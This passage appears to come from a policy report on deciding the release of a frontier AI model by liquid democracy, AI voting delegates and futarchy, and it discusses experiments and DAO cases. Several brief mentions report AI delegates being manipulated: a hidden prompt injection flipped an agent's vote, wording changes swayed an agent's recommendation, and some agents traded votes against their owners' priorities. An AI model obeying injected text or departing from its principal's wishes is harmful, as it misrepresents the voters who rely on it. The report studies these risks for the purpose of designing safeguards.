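The theorem allows for networks in which everyone happens to know the same expert. In *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021) instead let anyone delegate to anyone and drew people's abilities at random. They analysed three patterns of behaviour:

- Everybody is equally likely to delegate, and those who do choose at random among people more competent than themselves.
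- Less competent people are more likely to delegate, but they choose a delegate completely at random.
- Everybody is equally likely to delegate, and more competent people are somewhat more likely to be chosen.

In all three, the largest share of the vote held by any delegate almost certainly shrinks towards zero as the group grows, while the people who end up voting are better informed than the group as a whole. Delegation therefore has both properties that Kahng and colleagues wanted, even though Halpern and colleagues counted every vote caught in a loop as wrong.

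The result is encouraging, but it assumes that people choose delegates without looking at whom others have chosen and that each person has a single level of competence. The second assumption can be misleading when important news arrives after people have delegated. Suppose an outside audit of the model is due just before the vote, and it is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. Ordinary members are right 60% of the time either way. Specialists follow audits closely, so they are right 95% of the time after an accurate one but only 40% after a misleading one. Their average of 67.5% makes them look like the better choice. But after a misleading audit, a large group that delegates to many specialists will almost always be wrong, whereas a direct vote would almost always be right.

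Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) proved in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* that delegating to whoever is better on average can do harm this way. Their most cautious remedy is to delegate only to people who would do better whatever the news turns out to be. An easier option is for the regulator to publish the audit early enough for members to take their votes back.

### What people do when they can delegate

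*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on whether people delegate sensibly. It compares three systems: one where everyone votes, one where people may delegate to an expert, and one where people may abstain. Abstention is a useful comparison because it also lets badly informed people step aside, but it spreads their influence among everyone who still votes instead of giving it to one person.

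In the first experiment, 300 people tried to work out whether a prize was in a green or a purple box. Each received a message naming a colour and learned the probability that it was right, which was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for the others. Groups had either 5 members, including one expert, or 15 members, including three. Conditions were good for delegation because everyone in a group wanted the same result and the software showed them who the experts were.

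In theory, some delegation always beats having everyone vote in this setting, as long as there are at least two non-experts. The possible gain is small, though:

| Group | Everyone votes | Ideal delegation | Ideal abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members | 71.7% right | 73.1% right | 72.4% right |
| 15 members | 83.2% right | 84.3% right | 84.9% right |

To get these gains, people should delegate only when they know almost nothing. In the group of 5, someone whose message is 55% reliable should vote, even though the expert's is 70% reliable. About 21% of non-experts should delegate in the smaller groups and 16% in the larger ones. Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times that often, but they abstained about as often as they should have, around 40% of the time.

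The second experiment tested whether the exact percentages had misled people. 550 participants watched 300 dots for one second and said whether a small fraction of them was drifting left or right. Participants didn't know exactly how accurate they or the experts were. The experts were the 20% of participants who had recently done best. On the easier version of the task, the experts were right 63% of the time and everyone else 58%, but participants guessed that the experts were right 71% of the time. Participants again delegated much more often than they abstained.

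The three systems usually reached the same decision, so Mooers and colleagues used their data to simulate each experiment 100,000 times and looked only at decisions where the systems differed. The table shows how often having everyone vote did better.

| Task and group size | Everyone voting beat delegation | Everyone voting beat abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, 5 | 70% of simulations | 44% |
| Boxes, 15 | 67% | 31% |
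| Dots, 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Dots, 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Dots, 125 | 95% | 48% |

Mooers and colleagues suspect that people compare themselves with the expert and forget that everyone else is doing the same. In the groups of 5, people whose own message was at least 65% reliable still delegated 37% of the time but abstained only 9% of the time.

Other studies have found results more favorable to delegation. Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked groups of people who knew each other to answer general-knowledge questions and choose their own delegates. Mooers and colleagues report encouraging results on whom people chose and how widely they spread their votes. But the groups didn't answer significantly more questions correctly than they would have by majority vote.

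None of these experiments accounts for the most practical reason to delegate, which is that studying a question takes time. Experts could also be much more accurate than other voters than they were here. If the expert in a group of 5 is right 90% of the time and the others 50% to 70%, ideal delegation improves the group's chance of being right by 14%, but ideal abstention improves it by almost exactly the same amount. For a factual question, the regulator would probably do as well by telling people they may leave it blank as by letting them delegate.

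### Delegates who vote for themselves

The case for delegation is different when the question is about values, because people who abstain are not represented at all. Li and Pournaras simulated this with data from 222 surveyed voters in Aarau, the Swiss city whose residents divided a budget among local projects. In the simulation, the half with the least political expertise stayed at home. These people were younger on average, and without their votes two projects they liked, a free clothes exchange and a boule court, would have lost their funding.

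Letting the missing voters delegate to experts with similar ages, neighbourhoods and politics made things slightly worse. The experts voted for what they wanted themselves, and the clothes exchange still went unfunded in 98% of simulations. Delegates did better when they voted on behalf of their supporters, and best when they cast the average ballot of everyone they represented. This raised agreement with the full vote by 7% compared with the missing voters staying at home, and both projects always regained their funding. Holding a small election among the supporters raised agreement by only 2%.

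To do either, a delegate has to find out what their supporters want. In the release decision, a doctor who holds 500 votes could survey those 500 people and split the votes accordingly. But supporters who have to fill in a survey might as well vote themselves.

### The German Pirate Party and the DAOs

The German Pirate Party, which campaigned for internet freedom and more open government, adopted a liquid democracy platform called LiquidFeedback in 2010. Halpern and colleagues recount that a linguistics professor collected so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* described his vote as "like a decree". In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) analysed almost the entire life of the platform. They found a few super-voters who could in theory have decided many results, but who often voted with the majority and didn't use all their power.

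The super-voters' good behaviour is reassuring about them, but it is weaker evidence about the system. They were party members deciding party business, and no company stood to make billions from changing their minds. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) points out that their good behaviour doesn't make it less desirable to spread power more evenly.

More money is at stake in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage their funds and rules through blockchain software and votes by token holders. Hall and Miyazaki (2024), in *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?*, studied 18 DAOs with over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders had delegated 17% of the tokens, and the delegations were concentrated among the most popular delegates. Small holders were more likely to delegate, and more active voters received more delegations, which suggests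 that people chose their delegates with some care. Websites that helped people find delegates increased both delegation and voting, but delegates still voted on only about a third of proposals.

In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) examined five large DAOs using records up to June 2025. At ENS, which manages readable names for blockchain addresses, a single delegate held more than half of the delegated voting power. At least 13 delegates were needed to reach half at Compound, a lending service, and 16 at Uniswap, a token exchange whose tokens were worth $2.19 billion in March 2026.

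Unequal ownership explains much of this, since only 19 addresses owned half of Compound's tokens to begin with. An election with one vote per person wouldn't start out so unequal. But delegations also clustered when Messias and Ide counted accounts instead of tokens. At ENS, 21 delegates had attracted half of the accounts that delegated, and the most popular had more than 6,600. Messias and Ide partly blame Tally, a website that many DAOs use to list delegates, because it sorts them by voting power unless visitors choose otherwise. A regulator that publishes a list of delegates should show it in random order.

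The DAO records contain less evidence about long chains. Most accounts that delegated to someone else delegated directly to a popular delegate, and 92% of Uniswap delegations were from accounts to themselves.

### Attacking the delegate

Under ordinary majority voting, the developer would have to bribe 11 people to reverse a 60 to 40 defeat. If one delegate on the winning side holds 11 votes, bribing that delegate is enough. Delegates' votes usually have to be public so that their supporters can check on them, but this also lets a briber confirm that a delegate voted as agreed.

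Delegation also creates a target that direct voting doesn't have, as Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy*. An attacker can pay people to change whom they delegate to, without bribing the delegates themselves. *Who won?* (2022) shows that working out which delegations to buy can be extremely hard for a computer. This offers only modest protection, because an attacker doesn't need the cheapest plan and can usually see who the biggest delegates are.

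Something close to this already happens at Arbitrum, another DAO, where people can openly buy delegated voting power for a single proposal. One user spent $10,000 to control votes worth $6.5 million, according to a CryptoSlate report that Li and Pournaras cite. Li and Pournaras also point to the US Electoral College, whose members formally choose the president. In 2016 they faced organised pressure and death threats, and two resigned instead of voting.

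Delegation also makes impersonation more rewarding, because stealing a popular delegate's password could gain an attacker thousands of votes instead of one. An attacker might also open an account in the name of a respected scientist, or spend a year building an invented expert's reputation with AI-written commentary. The developer could get much the same result legally by funding and promoting a real security researcher who already favours general release. An attacker who only wants to remove votes can knock a delegate offline just before the deadline.

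If the delegate is an AI system, one flaw or hidden instruction could affect everyone who relies on it.

### Caps, expiry dates and sealed delegation

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of votes one delegate can hold. If 40,000 people vote and the cap is 100, a briber who needs 5,000 votes has to win over at least 50 delegates. The system then needs a rule for votes above the cap. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* proposes that people name several delegates they would accept, so that software can choose among them to keep the largest number of votes held by any one delegate as small as possible. A cap doesn't stop a popular delegate from sending extra supporters to friends who will vote the same way.

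Delegates could also choose not to cast some of their votes. In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, Strnad (2025) finds that this partial abstention often leads to better decisions than transferring votes to other people. He assumes that everyone wants the right answer and knows how good their own information is, so his finding doesn't apply to a delegate who has taken a bribe.

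Delegations could expire after a year or so. This would stop delegates from building up power from people who have forgotten about them, and give anyone quietly buying influence less time to use it. But some people would forget to renew and lose their representation without noticing.

Li and Pournaras propose hiding delegations until voting ends. Each voter encrypts their list of delegates and backup ballot, and the software splits the key among a committee whose members release their parts only after the deadline. Until then, nobody can see which delegates are popular, so people can't follow the crowd. As in Taiwan's hackathon, voters can also resubmit until the deadline, so a receipt is of little use to a vote buyer. After the deadline everything becomes public, and anyone can check the count.

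They tested the design on the Aarau data by assuming that the 30% of delegates with the most votes fail to vote. The table shows the share of all ballots lost as a result.

| What voters submit | Delegations hidden | Delegations visible, strong herding |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 30.2% | 50.6% |
| Ranked delegates | 20.7% | 41.5% |
| Ranked delegates and a backup ballot | About 3% | About 3% |

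In data from 20 other elections, ranked delegates and backup ballots together cut the loss from 26% to 3% when delegations were hidden. Hiding delegations also spread power more evenly. In Aarau, the most popular delegate received 14% of first-choice delegations when delegations were hidden, and 64% when they were visible and herding was strong. In a separate simulation with chains of delegation, the top delegate held nearly all the votes when delegations were visible and about 24% when they were hidden.

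The figures for visible delegations depend on how strongly people follow the crowd, which nobody has measured in a liquid democracy. The table uses the top of the range found in other online networks. The 3% figure is closer to simple arithmetic, because about a tenth of voters are delegates, 30% of those delegates fail, and everyone else keeps their vote through a backup ballot.

Backup ballots therefore provide most of the protection against failures, and they don't need encryption. But people have to fill them in, and many delegated because they didn't want to decide. Backup ballots also don't protect against a delegate who takes a bribe, since that delegate still votes.

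Hiding delegations makes bribery harder by concealing who holds the most votes, although bribers could easily guess that a famous scientist holds many. This protection ends when the results come out. A briber can promise to pay people once the published records show that they did as they were told. The same records also identify the most powerful delegates before the next vote.

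## Letting an AI agent vote on a person's behalf

An AI delegate is an AI agent that votes or negotiates on behalf of a particular person. A human delegate with hundreds of supporters can't easily find out what each of them wants, and giving everyone their own AI delegate is supposed to solve this. César Hidalgo, who studies digital democracy, introduced the idea in 2018. Researchers often call the agent's model of that person's preferences a digital twin.

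### From an interview to a ballot

Suppose the regulator holds several public votes a year and Ana wants an agent to handle them. It would work roughly like this:

1. Ana describes her background, her values and her views on particular issues, preferably in her own words.
2. When a new question comes up, a language model reads what she said and estimates how likely she is to support each option.
3. The agent shows Ana the vote it plans to cast, with reasons. It either waits for her to confirm or votes unless she objects.
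4. Afterwards, Ana can correct the agent or take away its right to vote.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this for people who own shares through mutual funds. Fund managers usually vote for these investors, and when Vanguard ran a pilot that let them choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible opted in. Under the proposal, the fund would add up the agents' estimates, weighting each by how much the person has invested. This is a plan for asset managers to try, so there are no results yet.

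Agents can also differ in whether they follow a person's stated preferences or estimate what the person would think with more information. Say Ana opposes general release because she thinks hospitals haven't repaired their systems, and then an audit shows that they have. An agent that follows her stated preferences votes against release, while one that estimates what she would think after reading the audit might vote for it. Fulay and colleagues hope that agents will eventually make such estimates.

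Ana can check an agent that copies her vote by voting herself and comparing, but she can't easily check one that votes as she would if she were better informed, because she hasn't read the audit. A supplier could pass off its own opinion as the one she would hold after reading it. A deliberative poll would test such agents fairly. They would see only what participants said before the event and try to predict what those people think after it.

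### The Brazilian study

The best-known test of copying is in the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's dissertation, written with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo and first published in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to choose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices among 67 policies.

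The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the choices of the other half. They gave the models only details such as each person's age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 77% of the time, and the next three about 70%.

A simpler method is to assume that people on the left always pick Lula's policies and people on the right always pick Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's policies, every model predicted that choice at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The rule also can't predict anything when both policies come from the same candidate, whereas the models were right 65% to 77% of the time in those cases.

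Predictions also helped to estimate what the whole group wanted. The preferences of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity among all 267. Adding predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points. The predictions helped most when there was hardly any real data, which is also when their errors are hardest to notice.

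All six models predicted left-wing and college-educated people better than others. Some also changed their answers when the two policies swapped places, in some cases giving the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time.

### Newer models and social groups

Those models are now several generations old. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested a much newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, alongside the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The models received profiles of real American voters and predicted whom each had voted for. These are the results for the 2020 presidential election, with 5,141 voters:

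| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes predicted correctly | 85% | 86% |
| Error in the Democrats' overall share | 3 points | 1 point |
| Democratic share among men | 11 points too low | 3 points too low |
| Among people with no education beyond high school | 11 points too low | 6 points too low |
| Among Native Americans | 14 points too high | 14 points too high |

The figure for Native Americans is imprecise because there were only 89 of them, but the errors for men and less educated people appeared in all three elections tested. Claude made the gap between men and women about three times as large as the real gap. When given only a voter's gender, it chose the same candidate for everyone of that gender. Giving it a full profile reduced this stereotyping but did not eliminate it.

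An accuracy of 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because the profiles included each voter's ideology, which makes a choice between two parties fairly easy to guess. Agents with that accuracy can also get the overall result wrong. Suppose 1,000 people use agents, 530 of them prefer vetted access to general release, and the agents cast 150 votes incorrectly. If the agents misread both sides at about the same rate, they get roughly 80 supporters and 70 opponents wrong, and vetted access still wins with 520 votes. If they misread 100 supporters and 50 opponents, it loses with 480.

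Which groups lose out seems to depend on the question. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found no clear difference in how well LLMs predicted men's and women's opinions on policy. The predictions were best for moderates and got worse towards both ends of the political spectrum. That would be a problem in a vote on AI, where people at the extremes may care the most.

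Longer interviews help agents answer as the person would. *AI Awareness* (2025) describes agents built from interviews with over 1,000 people. The agents matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, and they showed less demographic bias. Because people didn't always repeat their own answers, the agents matched the actual answers less than 85% of the time.

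*Training AI to Govern for Us*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes a test at Stanford with less impressive results. Thirty students voted on ten real shareholder proposals and later trained agents to represent them. The agents matched their owners' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two agents matched all ten votes. One's owner had asked it for the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other's had told it to argue with him. If every agent had the same 62% chance on each vote, two perfect scores would be unlikely (about 3%), so some agents probably were better than others. But two cases are too few to show that the interviewing method was the reason.

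### Agents for Swiss parties

Gudiño-Rosero also built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using their votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. For each of 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote, an agent uses this record to explain how its lawmaker voted in parliament, but never votes itself. Another model then drafts a statement for the whole party and revises it over five rounds, in a process much like the Habermas Machine's.

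These statements covered more of the Centre party's internal factions than its own press releases did on 9 of 10 proposals, but they did so for the Evangelical People's Party on only 3 of 7. However, the agents themselves judged how well each text represented their lawmakers. Gudiño-Rosero compared the agents' ratings of the press releases with ratings based on what the same lawmakers said about the proposals, and found a correlation of 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for the Centre. The Centre's result therefore depends on agents that represent its lawmakers poorly. Press releases are also easy to beat on this measure, because parties write them to look united.

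### 150 agents at Arbitrum

Arbitrum, the DAO where people can buy votes for a single proposal, has tried AI delegates in real decisions. In September 2024 it lent the voting power of 7 million of its tokens to Event Horizon, a project meant to get more small holders to vote by giving each of them extra votes. For six months, only 10 to 15 people voted on a typical proposal. Event Horizon concluded that voting was too much work, so it let users create an AI agent to vote for them, which took a few questions and less than two minutes. Within two weeks the project had about 150 voters, according to Event Horizon's *The mission*.

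An agent's vote is weaker evidence of participation than it looks. In Event Horizon's design, an agent keeps voting for its owner until told otherwise, even if the owner has forgotten about it. The project had also just dealt with an incident involving fake participants, and it admits that it can't be certain each agent belongs to a different person. It asks whether 10 people voting by hand are better than 10,000 agents with 90% accuracy, but doesn't report how accurate its own agents are.

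L2BEAT, another participant in the DAO, pointed out that members had never approved the switch to AI. It called a vote, and the most popular option cut Event Horizon's voting power to 100,000 tokens. The other 6.9 million went back to the treasury, as *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* records. Several delegates who supported the cut still wanted the experiment to continue on a smaller scale.

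### Wording, drift and other agents

Hall also built an agent for himself and another that imitated ISS, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, he reports that the second agent agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 proposals. Small changes to its instructions, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed how often it agreed. Adding a passage that claimed support from major investors flipped its recommendation on a Disney proposal. A prompt injection hidden from human readers flipped his personal agent's decision.

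Hall expects campaigns to start testing the wording of ballot measures on the main AI models. A developer that wants general release could test its application the same way, trying hundreds of versions in private and submitting the one that most agents favour.

Agents also go out of date. Ana's views on AI may change a lot in a year, while her agent still relies on last January's interview. If the supplier updates the model, thousands of votes could change at once even though no voter has changed their mind.

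Dealing with other agents can also cause trouble. In a second Stanford session, the students' agents each got 100 tokens and could argue and trade votes on three divisive proposals, while their owners watched but couldn't intervene. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its owner cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two, which pleased him. Another switched sides on the proposal its owner cared about most, without a clear reason. Many paid for votes they already had. This was a single run with play money, but it suggests that an agent that bargains, or spends credits under quadratic voting, has to know how much its owner cares about each proposal as well as which side they're on.

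Some agents are designed to take account of how other people are reacting to a proposal. *DAO-AI* (2025) describes one that looks at forum discussions, market reactions and the votes cast so far before it votes, and its justification is supposed to reflect community sentiment. If most voters used agents like this, the first few votes could influence all the rest.

### How 1,000 agents can count as 17

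Suppose 1,000 people use agents that all run on the same model, and the vote depends on whether most hospitals will have repaired their systems by June. One time in five, the model misreads the evidence and every agent gets the answer wrong. The rest of the time, each agent independently has a 75% chance of being right. Overall, each agent is right 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.75).

| Who votes | Each is right | The majority is right |
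|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people judging independently | 60% | Almost always |
| 1,000 agents on one model | 60% | 80% |
| 17 people judging independently | 60% | 80% |

The 1,000 agents are therefore only as reliable as 17 independent people. Adding another million agents wouldn't help, because they would all make the same mistake one time in five. The same problem arises when everyone delegates to one specialist, except that here the voters may not realise they share a delegate.

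Real models share errors. When Qi and colleagues ran Claude five times on each profile, it gave the same vote every time for over 99% of voters, so taking the majority of the five answers barely helped. Using models from several suppliers is better but probably not a complete solution. Claude and Llama, made by different companies, were wrong about men and less educated voters in the same direction. In the Brazilian study, the majority prediction of the six models worked no better than single models.

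A dominant supplier of voting agents would also have a lot of power. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing its human voting advisers with an AI system that covers $7 trillion of clients' assets. If the developer under review supplied the model behind most people's agents, it could win a release vote by making a small change to the model that no voter would see.

### Wider participation or lost judgement

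Supporters of AI delegates point out that most people don't vote on most things. Event Horizon argues that it makes no difference whether a person or an agent casts the vote, as long as it expresses what the person wants. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-inventor of quadratic funding, suggested that DAO members use AI "stewards" trained on their past actions, partly to reduce dependence on large token holders. Fulay and colleagues add that small investors have so little influence today that agents could hardly reduce it, and that an agent's explanations might get some of them interested.

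In *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, BeTrueCore accepts Buterin's diagnosis but wants people to cast their own votes, with encryption to protect them from social pressure. Ahn and colleagues, in a chapter of the handbook that Pournaras and colleagues introduce, argue that democracy must remain a human practice of judgement and disagreement.

One worry is that someone who never thinks through a release decision will find it hard to tell whether their agent did so properly, so using the agent gradually weakens their ability to supervise it. Another is "gradual disempowerment", described in work by Kulveit and colleagues that Fulay and colleagues cite, in which people slowly lose real influence over decisions even though the AI systems acted in their interest at first. Companies and politicians try to persuade voters because voters can change their minds, but if agents cast the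 votes, it makes more sense for them to study the agents.

Whether an agent helps depends largely on what the person would do without one. For an investor who has never voted, even a mediocre agent may be an improvement. For a member of the regulator's panel, whose job is to hear evidence and think about it, an agent would defeat the purpose. The argument about the button also relies on people already knowing what they want. Few people have a settled view on releasing a particular frontier model, so their agents would mostly be guessing. The Stanford students found that the agent sometimes put into words a principle they recognised as their own, but at other times they felt it was doing their thinking for them.

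There is little evidence on how years of using an agent would affect people's judgement. Fulay and colleagues want pilots that follow investors over time to find out.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The most useful safeguard is an exam in which an agent must predict its owner's answers to questions it hasn't seen before it may vote. Ten questions are too few, because an agent that is right 62% of the time would still score at least 80% about 20% of the time. With 50 questions, it would do so less than 1% of the time.

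What the agent knows about its owner also matters, and intuition is a poor guide to what to leave out. Qi and colleagues tried several remedies on Claude with the 2020 data:

| Remedy | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Leave out gender | Largest error for a gender fell by 42% |
| Leave out education | Largest error for an education group fell by 64% |
| Leave out race | Average error for racial groups rose by 42% |
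| Tell the model not to under-represent the voter's racial group | Largest error for a racial group roughly doubled |
| Ask five times and take the majority | No significant change |

None of these changes noticeably reduced accuracy for individuals, so a regulator that checked only accuracy would have missed both the improvements and the damage. A regulator should also measure errors by group, and it should do so on questions like its own because these results come from presidential elections.

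The regulator could guard against tricks of wording by giving each agent the question in several neutral versions, with the options in different orders. If the agent's vote changes, the decision would go back to its owner. Hall recommends warning users in such cases, and the inconsistent answers in Brazil suggest that the test would catch real problems.

Event Horizon offered to have its agents abstain whenever they were likely to decide a contentious vote. This protects everyone else from the agents' mistakes, but it leaves the agents' owners with no say when it matters most. A limit on how many votes one supplier's model can cast would be fairer, although suppliers could get around it by selling the same model under different names.

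Agents' voting rights should expire. Blockchain accounts can already enforce this by giving an agent permissions that run out after a set time. Software can't yet prove, however, that an agent voted as its owner would have wanted. *Toward Web 4.0* notes that current methods can't formally verify even a fairly small language model.

The remaining option is for owners to confirm their agents' votes. Event Horizon lets users preview their agent's vote and step in, but it doesn't report how many do. For a release decision, the regulator should count only ballots that people have confirmed. It could publish the agents' unconfirmed predictions separately, as a rough poll of the people who didn't vote.

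## Choosing the option that a market expects to work best

An agent that votes exactly as Ana would vote will repeat her mistakes about hospital security. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system in which people decide only what they want and traders do the forecasting. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its calculation, while traders bet on how high it will be with and without each proposed policy. If the prices clearly show that a policy would raise expected welfare, it becomes law.

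Hanson's argument assumes that democracies fail mainly because they don't use the information available to them, that speculative markets are the best institutions for gathering it, and that people can tell afterwards whether a country has done well. To support the claim about markets, he points out that betting markets were closer than major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections. Markets also beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales 6 times out of 8. This is good evidence about forecasting, but the election comparisons don't test how well markets work when their prices determine the decision.

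### Prices, payouts and refunds

Suppose the law gives the regulator a score from 0 to 100, which a statistics office will calculate two years after the release decision. The score rises when patients get better treatments and falls when cyberattacks shut hospitals. For each option, traders can buy and sell a contract that pays $1 per point if the regulator chooses that option. If it chooses another one, the exchange cancels the contract's trades and refunds both sides.

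| Contract | Price when trading ends | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | $52 | Trades cancelled |
| Vetted access | $61 | Adopted; pays out in two years |
| General release | $57 | Trades cancelled |

Suppose Ana bought ten vetted access contracts from Ben at $58 each. She paid in $580 and he put up $420, so the exchange holds the $1,000 it would owe if the score reached 100. If the score turns out to be 66, Ana receives $660 and Ben $340, so she gains $80 and he loses $80. If it is 50, each receives $500, so Ben gains $80 and Ana loses $80. Dev, who spent $570 on general release contracts, gets his $570 back whatever the score.

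The refunds mean that Dev can ignore the question of which option will win. He only has to consider what would happen if the regulator chose general release. (Prices can still mislead, because the choice itself may reveal something about the world, a problem called decision selection bias.)

Refunds also weaken the incentive to reveal that an option is bad. Suppose Chloe works in hospital security and knows that general release would produce a score of 45. She sells those contracts at $57, the price falls and general release loses. Her information may have prevented a disaster, but the exchange cancels her trades and she earns nothing. Hanson discusses a similar problem for people who support unlikely proposals. He answers that any option has some chance of winning, and that the same knowledge may help traders bet on whichever policy does win. Subsidies for trading would also help, and in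 Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy Details* he suggests spending about a third of the value that proposals add on them.

The regulator also has to decide how large a price difference is enough to adopt a proposal. In one of Hanson's examples, the gap must average at least twice the difference between the best offers to buy and to sell in each of two consecutive weeks. If no proposal is clearly better, the existing policy stays. Anyone could propose a policy for a $100,000 fee and would receive $1 million if it passed.

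"Withhold" also needs a precise definition. If traders expect the regulator to release the model six months later anyway, the contracts for withholding and general release will trade at similar prices, even if the choice between a release and a long ban matters a great deal. Overcoming Bias suggests first asking the market whether to rule out reconsidering the proposal for a long time if it fails.

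### What to count

Hanson starts with GDP as the measure of welfare and would let representatives add things like lifespan, leisure, the environment and happiness. Such a broad measure might suit a national tax policy, but not the release of one model. A release that made a $30 trillion economy $3 billion larger would raise GDP by a hundredth of one percent, far too little for traders to price. Hanson recognises this problem and suggests narrower measures for narrower decisions.

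A regulator could consider several:

| Measure | When the result is known | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Days that hospitals lose to cyberattacks | Within months | Attackers may have used a different model |
| New medicines that the model helped to find | Often after many years | The model will be obsolete by then |
| Number of laboratories with access | Almost at once | It rewards wide access whether or not it does any good |
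| Near-disasters, as judged by independent experts | After a year or two | The experts may miss some or disagree |

A two-year score would probably favour caution, because attacks can happen within weeks while medicines have to go through trials. It would have the opposite bias for slow harms, such as a gradual concentration of economic power. Hanson gets around long delays by defining total welfare as this year's result plus the total as officials will define it next year. The regulator could similarly add an official estimate, made after two years, of the benefits still to come. Traders would then be predicting what officials will think as well as what will happen.

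Waiting also costs traders money. Someone who buys a vetted access contract at $61 and correctly thinks it is worth $64 makes about 5% over two years, which may be less than a savings account pays. Hanson would therefore settle bets in something like shares of an index fund, so that traders earn an ordinary return while they wait.

The weights matter as much as the list. Traders can't say how many days of closed hospitals one new medicine is worth, and changing that number could change which option wins. Strnad warns that a handful of people may determine the values built into a futarchy decision even when the members approve it in a routine vote. A panel chosen by lot could set the weights, but it would have to do so before anyone knew which company would benefit.

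Once something valuable depends on a score, people will try to raise the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Hanson recalls the proverbial Soviet factory whose nail quota was set by weight, so it made a few enormous nails. In the release case, hospitals might stop reporting attacks. The developer might pay for extra security at every hospital in the survey and withdraw it the day after the score is published. Representatives can cheat too, by writing the policy they want into the measure, such as by adding 30 points if the model goes on general release.

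Hanson would have several agencies calculate the score and use the middle result, and he would let courts strike out rigged definitions. He would not let markets approve proposals that substantially change how officials measure welfare. He also suggests a veto market, which forecasts welfare as representatives will define it a year later. If traders spot a flaw in the score and expect representatives to fix it, they can block a policy that exploits the flaw. For hospital attacks, the regulator could also wait until the two years end, then choose by lot which hospitals to inspect.

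### Outcomes in which nobody can collect

Suppose general release has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise leads to a score of 70. Vetted access has no such risk and leads to a score of 65. Even if extinction counts only as a score of zero, general release is worth 63 on average, so vetted access is better. But nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, so traders will pay up to $70 for a general release contract and only $65 for a vetted access contract, and the market picks general release.

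The same error occurs, to some degree, with any catastrophe that would close the exchange or make money worthless. Better forecasters don't help, because a trader who knows the exact risk still has no financial reason to include it in the price.

Hanson's solution is to adjust the score afterwards, using an estimate of how likely destruction had been. If experts conclude two years later that the world ran a 10% risk, they cut the score from 70 to 63, and traders who expect this will pay only $63. This works in theory, but the experts would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that didn't happen. If a dangerous model had hidden its preparations, they might find no sign of the danger. It seems safer for the regulator to set a limit on the risk of extinction and exclude any option that exceeds it before trading starts.

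### Optimism's contest

The best-documented test of futarchy with a chosen measure took place in 2025 at Optimism, which runs one of a family of related blockchains called the Superchain. Optimism wanted to give grants to the projects that would attract the most new deposits to these blockchains. It measured this by the growth in the dollar value of each project's deposits over the 84 days from March 20 to June 12.

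A play-money market and Optimism's usual Grants Council each picked five of the same 22 projects. Each chosen project received 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the market had 430 forecasters after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Suspected bots made up about nine in ten sign-ups, even though the market used only play money. About 89% of the remaining forecasters had never taken part in Optimism's governance.

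| | Picks |
|---|---|
| Both | Rocket Pool, SuperForm |
| Market only | Balancer & Beets, Avantis, Polynomial |
| Council only | Extra Finance, Gyroscope, Reservoir |

Deposits in the market's five picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's top five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of fifth place. If one council member had scored it slightly higher, the two results might have looked about equal. The market's picks included the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer that either side picked.

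The market's forecasts were poor. Traders expected deposits in the five winners to grow by about $239 million in total, but they grew by about $31 million. Traders expected $59 million of growth at Rocket Pool, whose deposits stayed at zero. Some people seem to have mistaken other projects' holdings of Rocket Pool's token for deposits in Rocket Pool itself, and only the deposits counted.

A market can rank projects well even if all its forecasts are too high, and awarding grants requires only the ranking. But a small change in the forecasts could have changed who received a grant. Polynomial ranked fifth and received one, while Silo ranked sixth and didn't, although their forecasts differed by less than a tenth of one percent. Under Hanson's requirement for a clear difference, the two would have tied.

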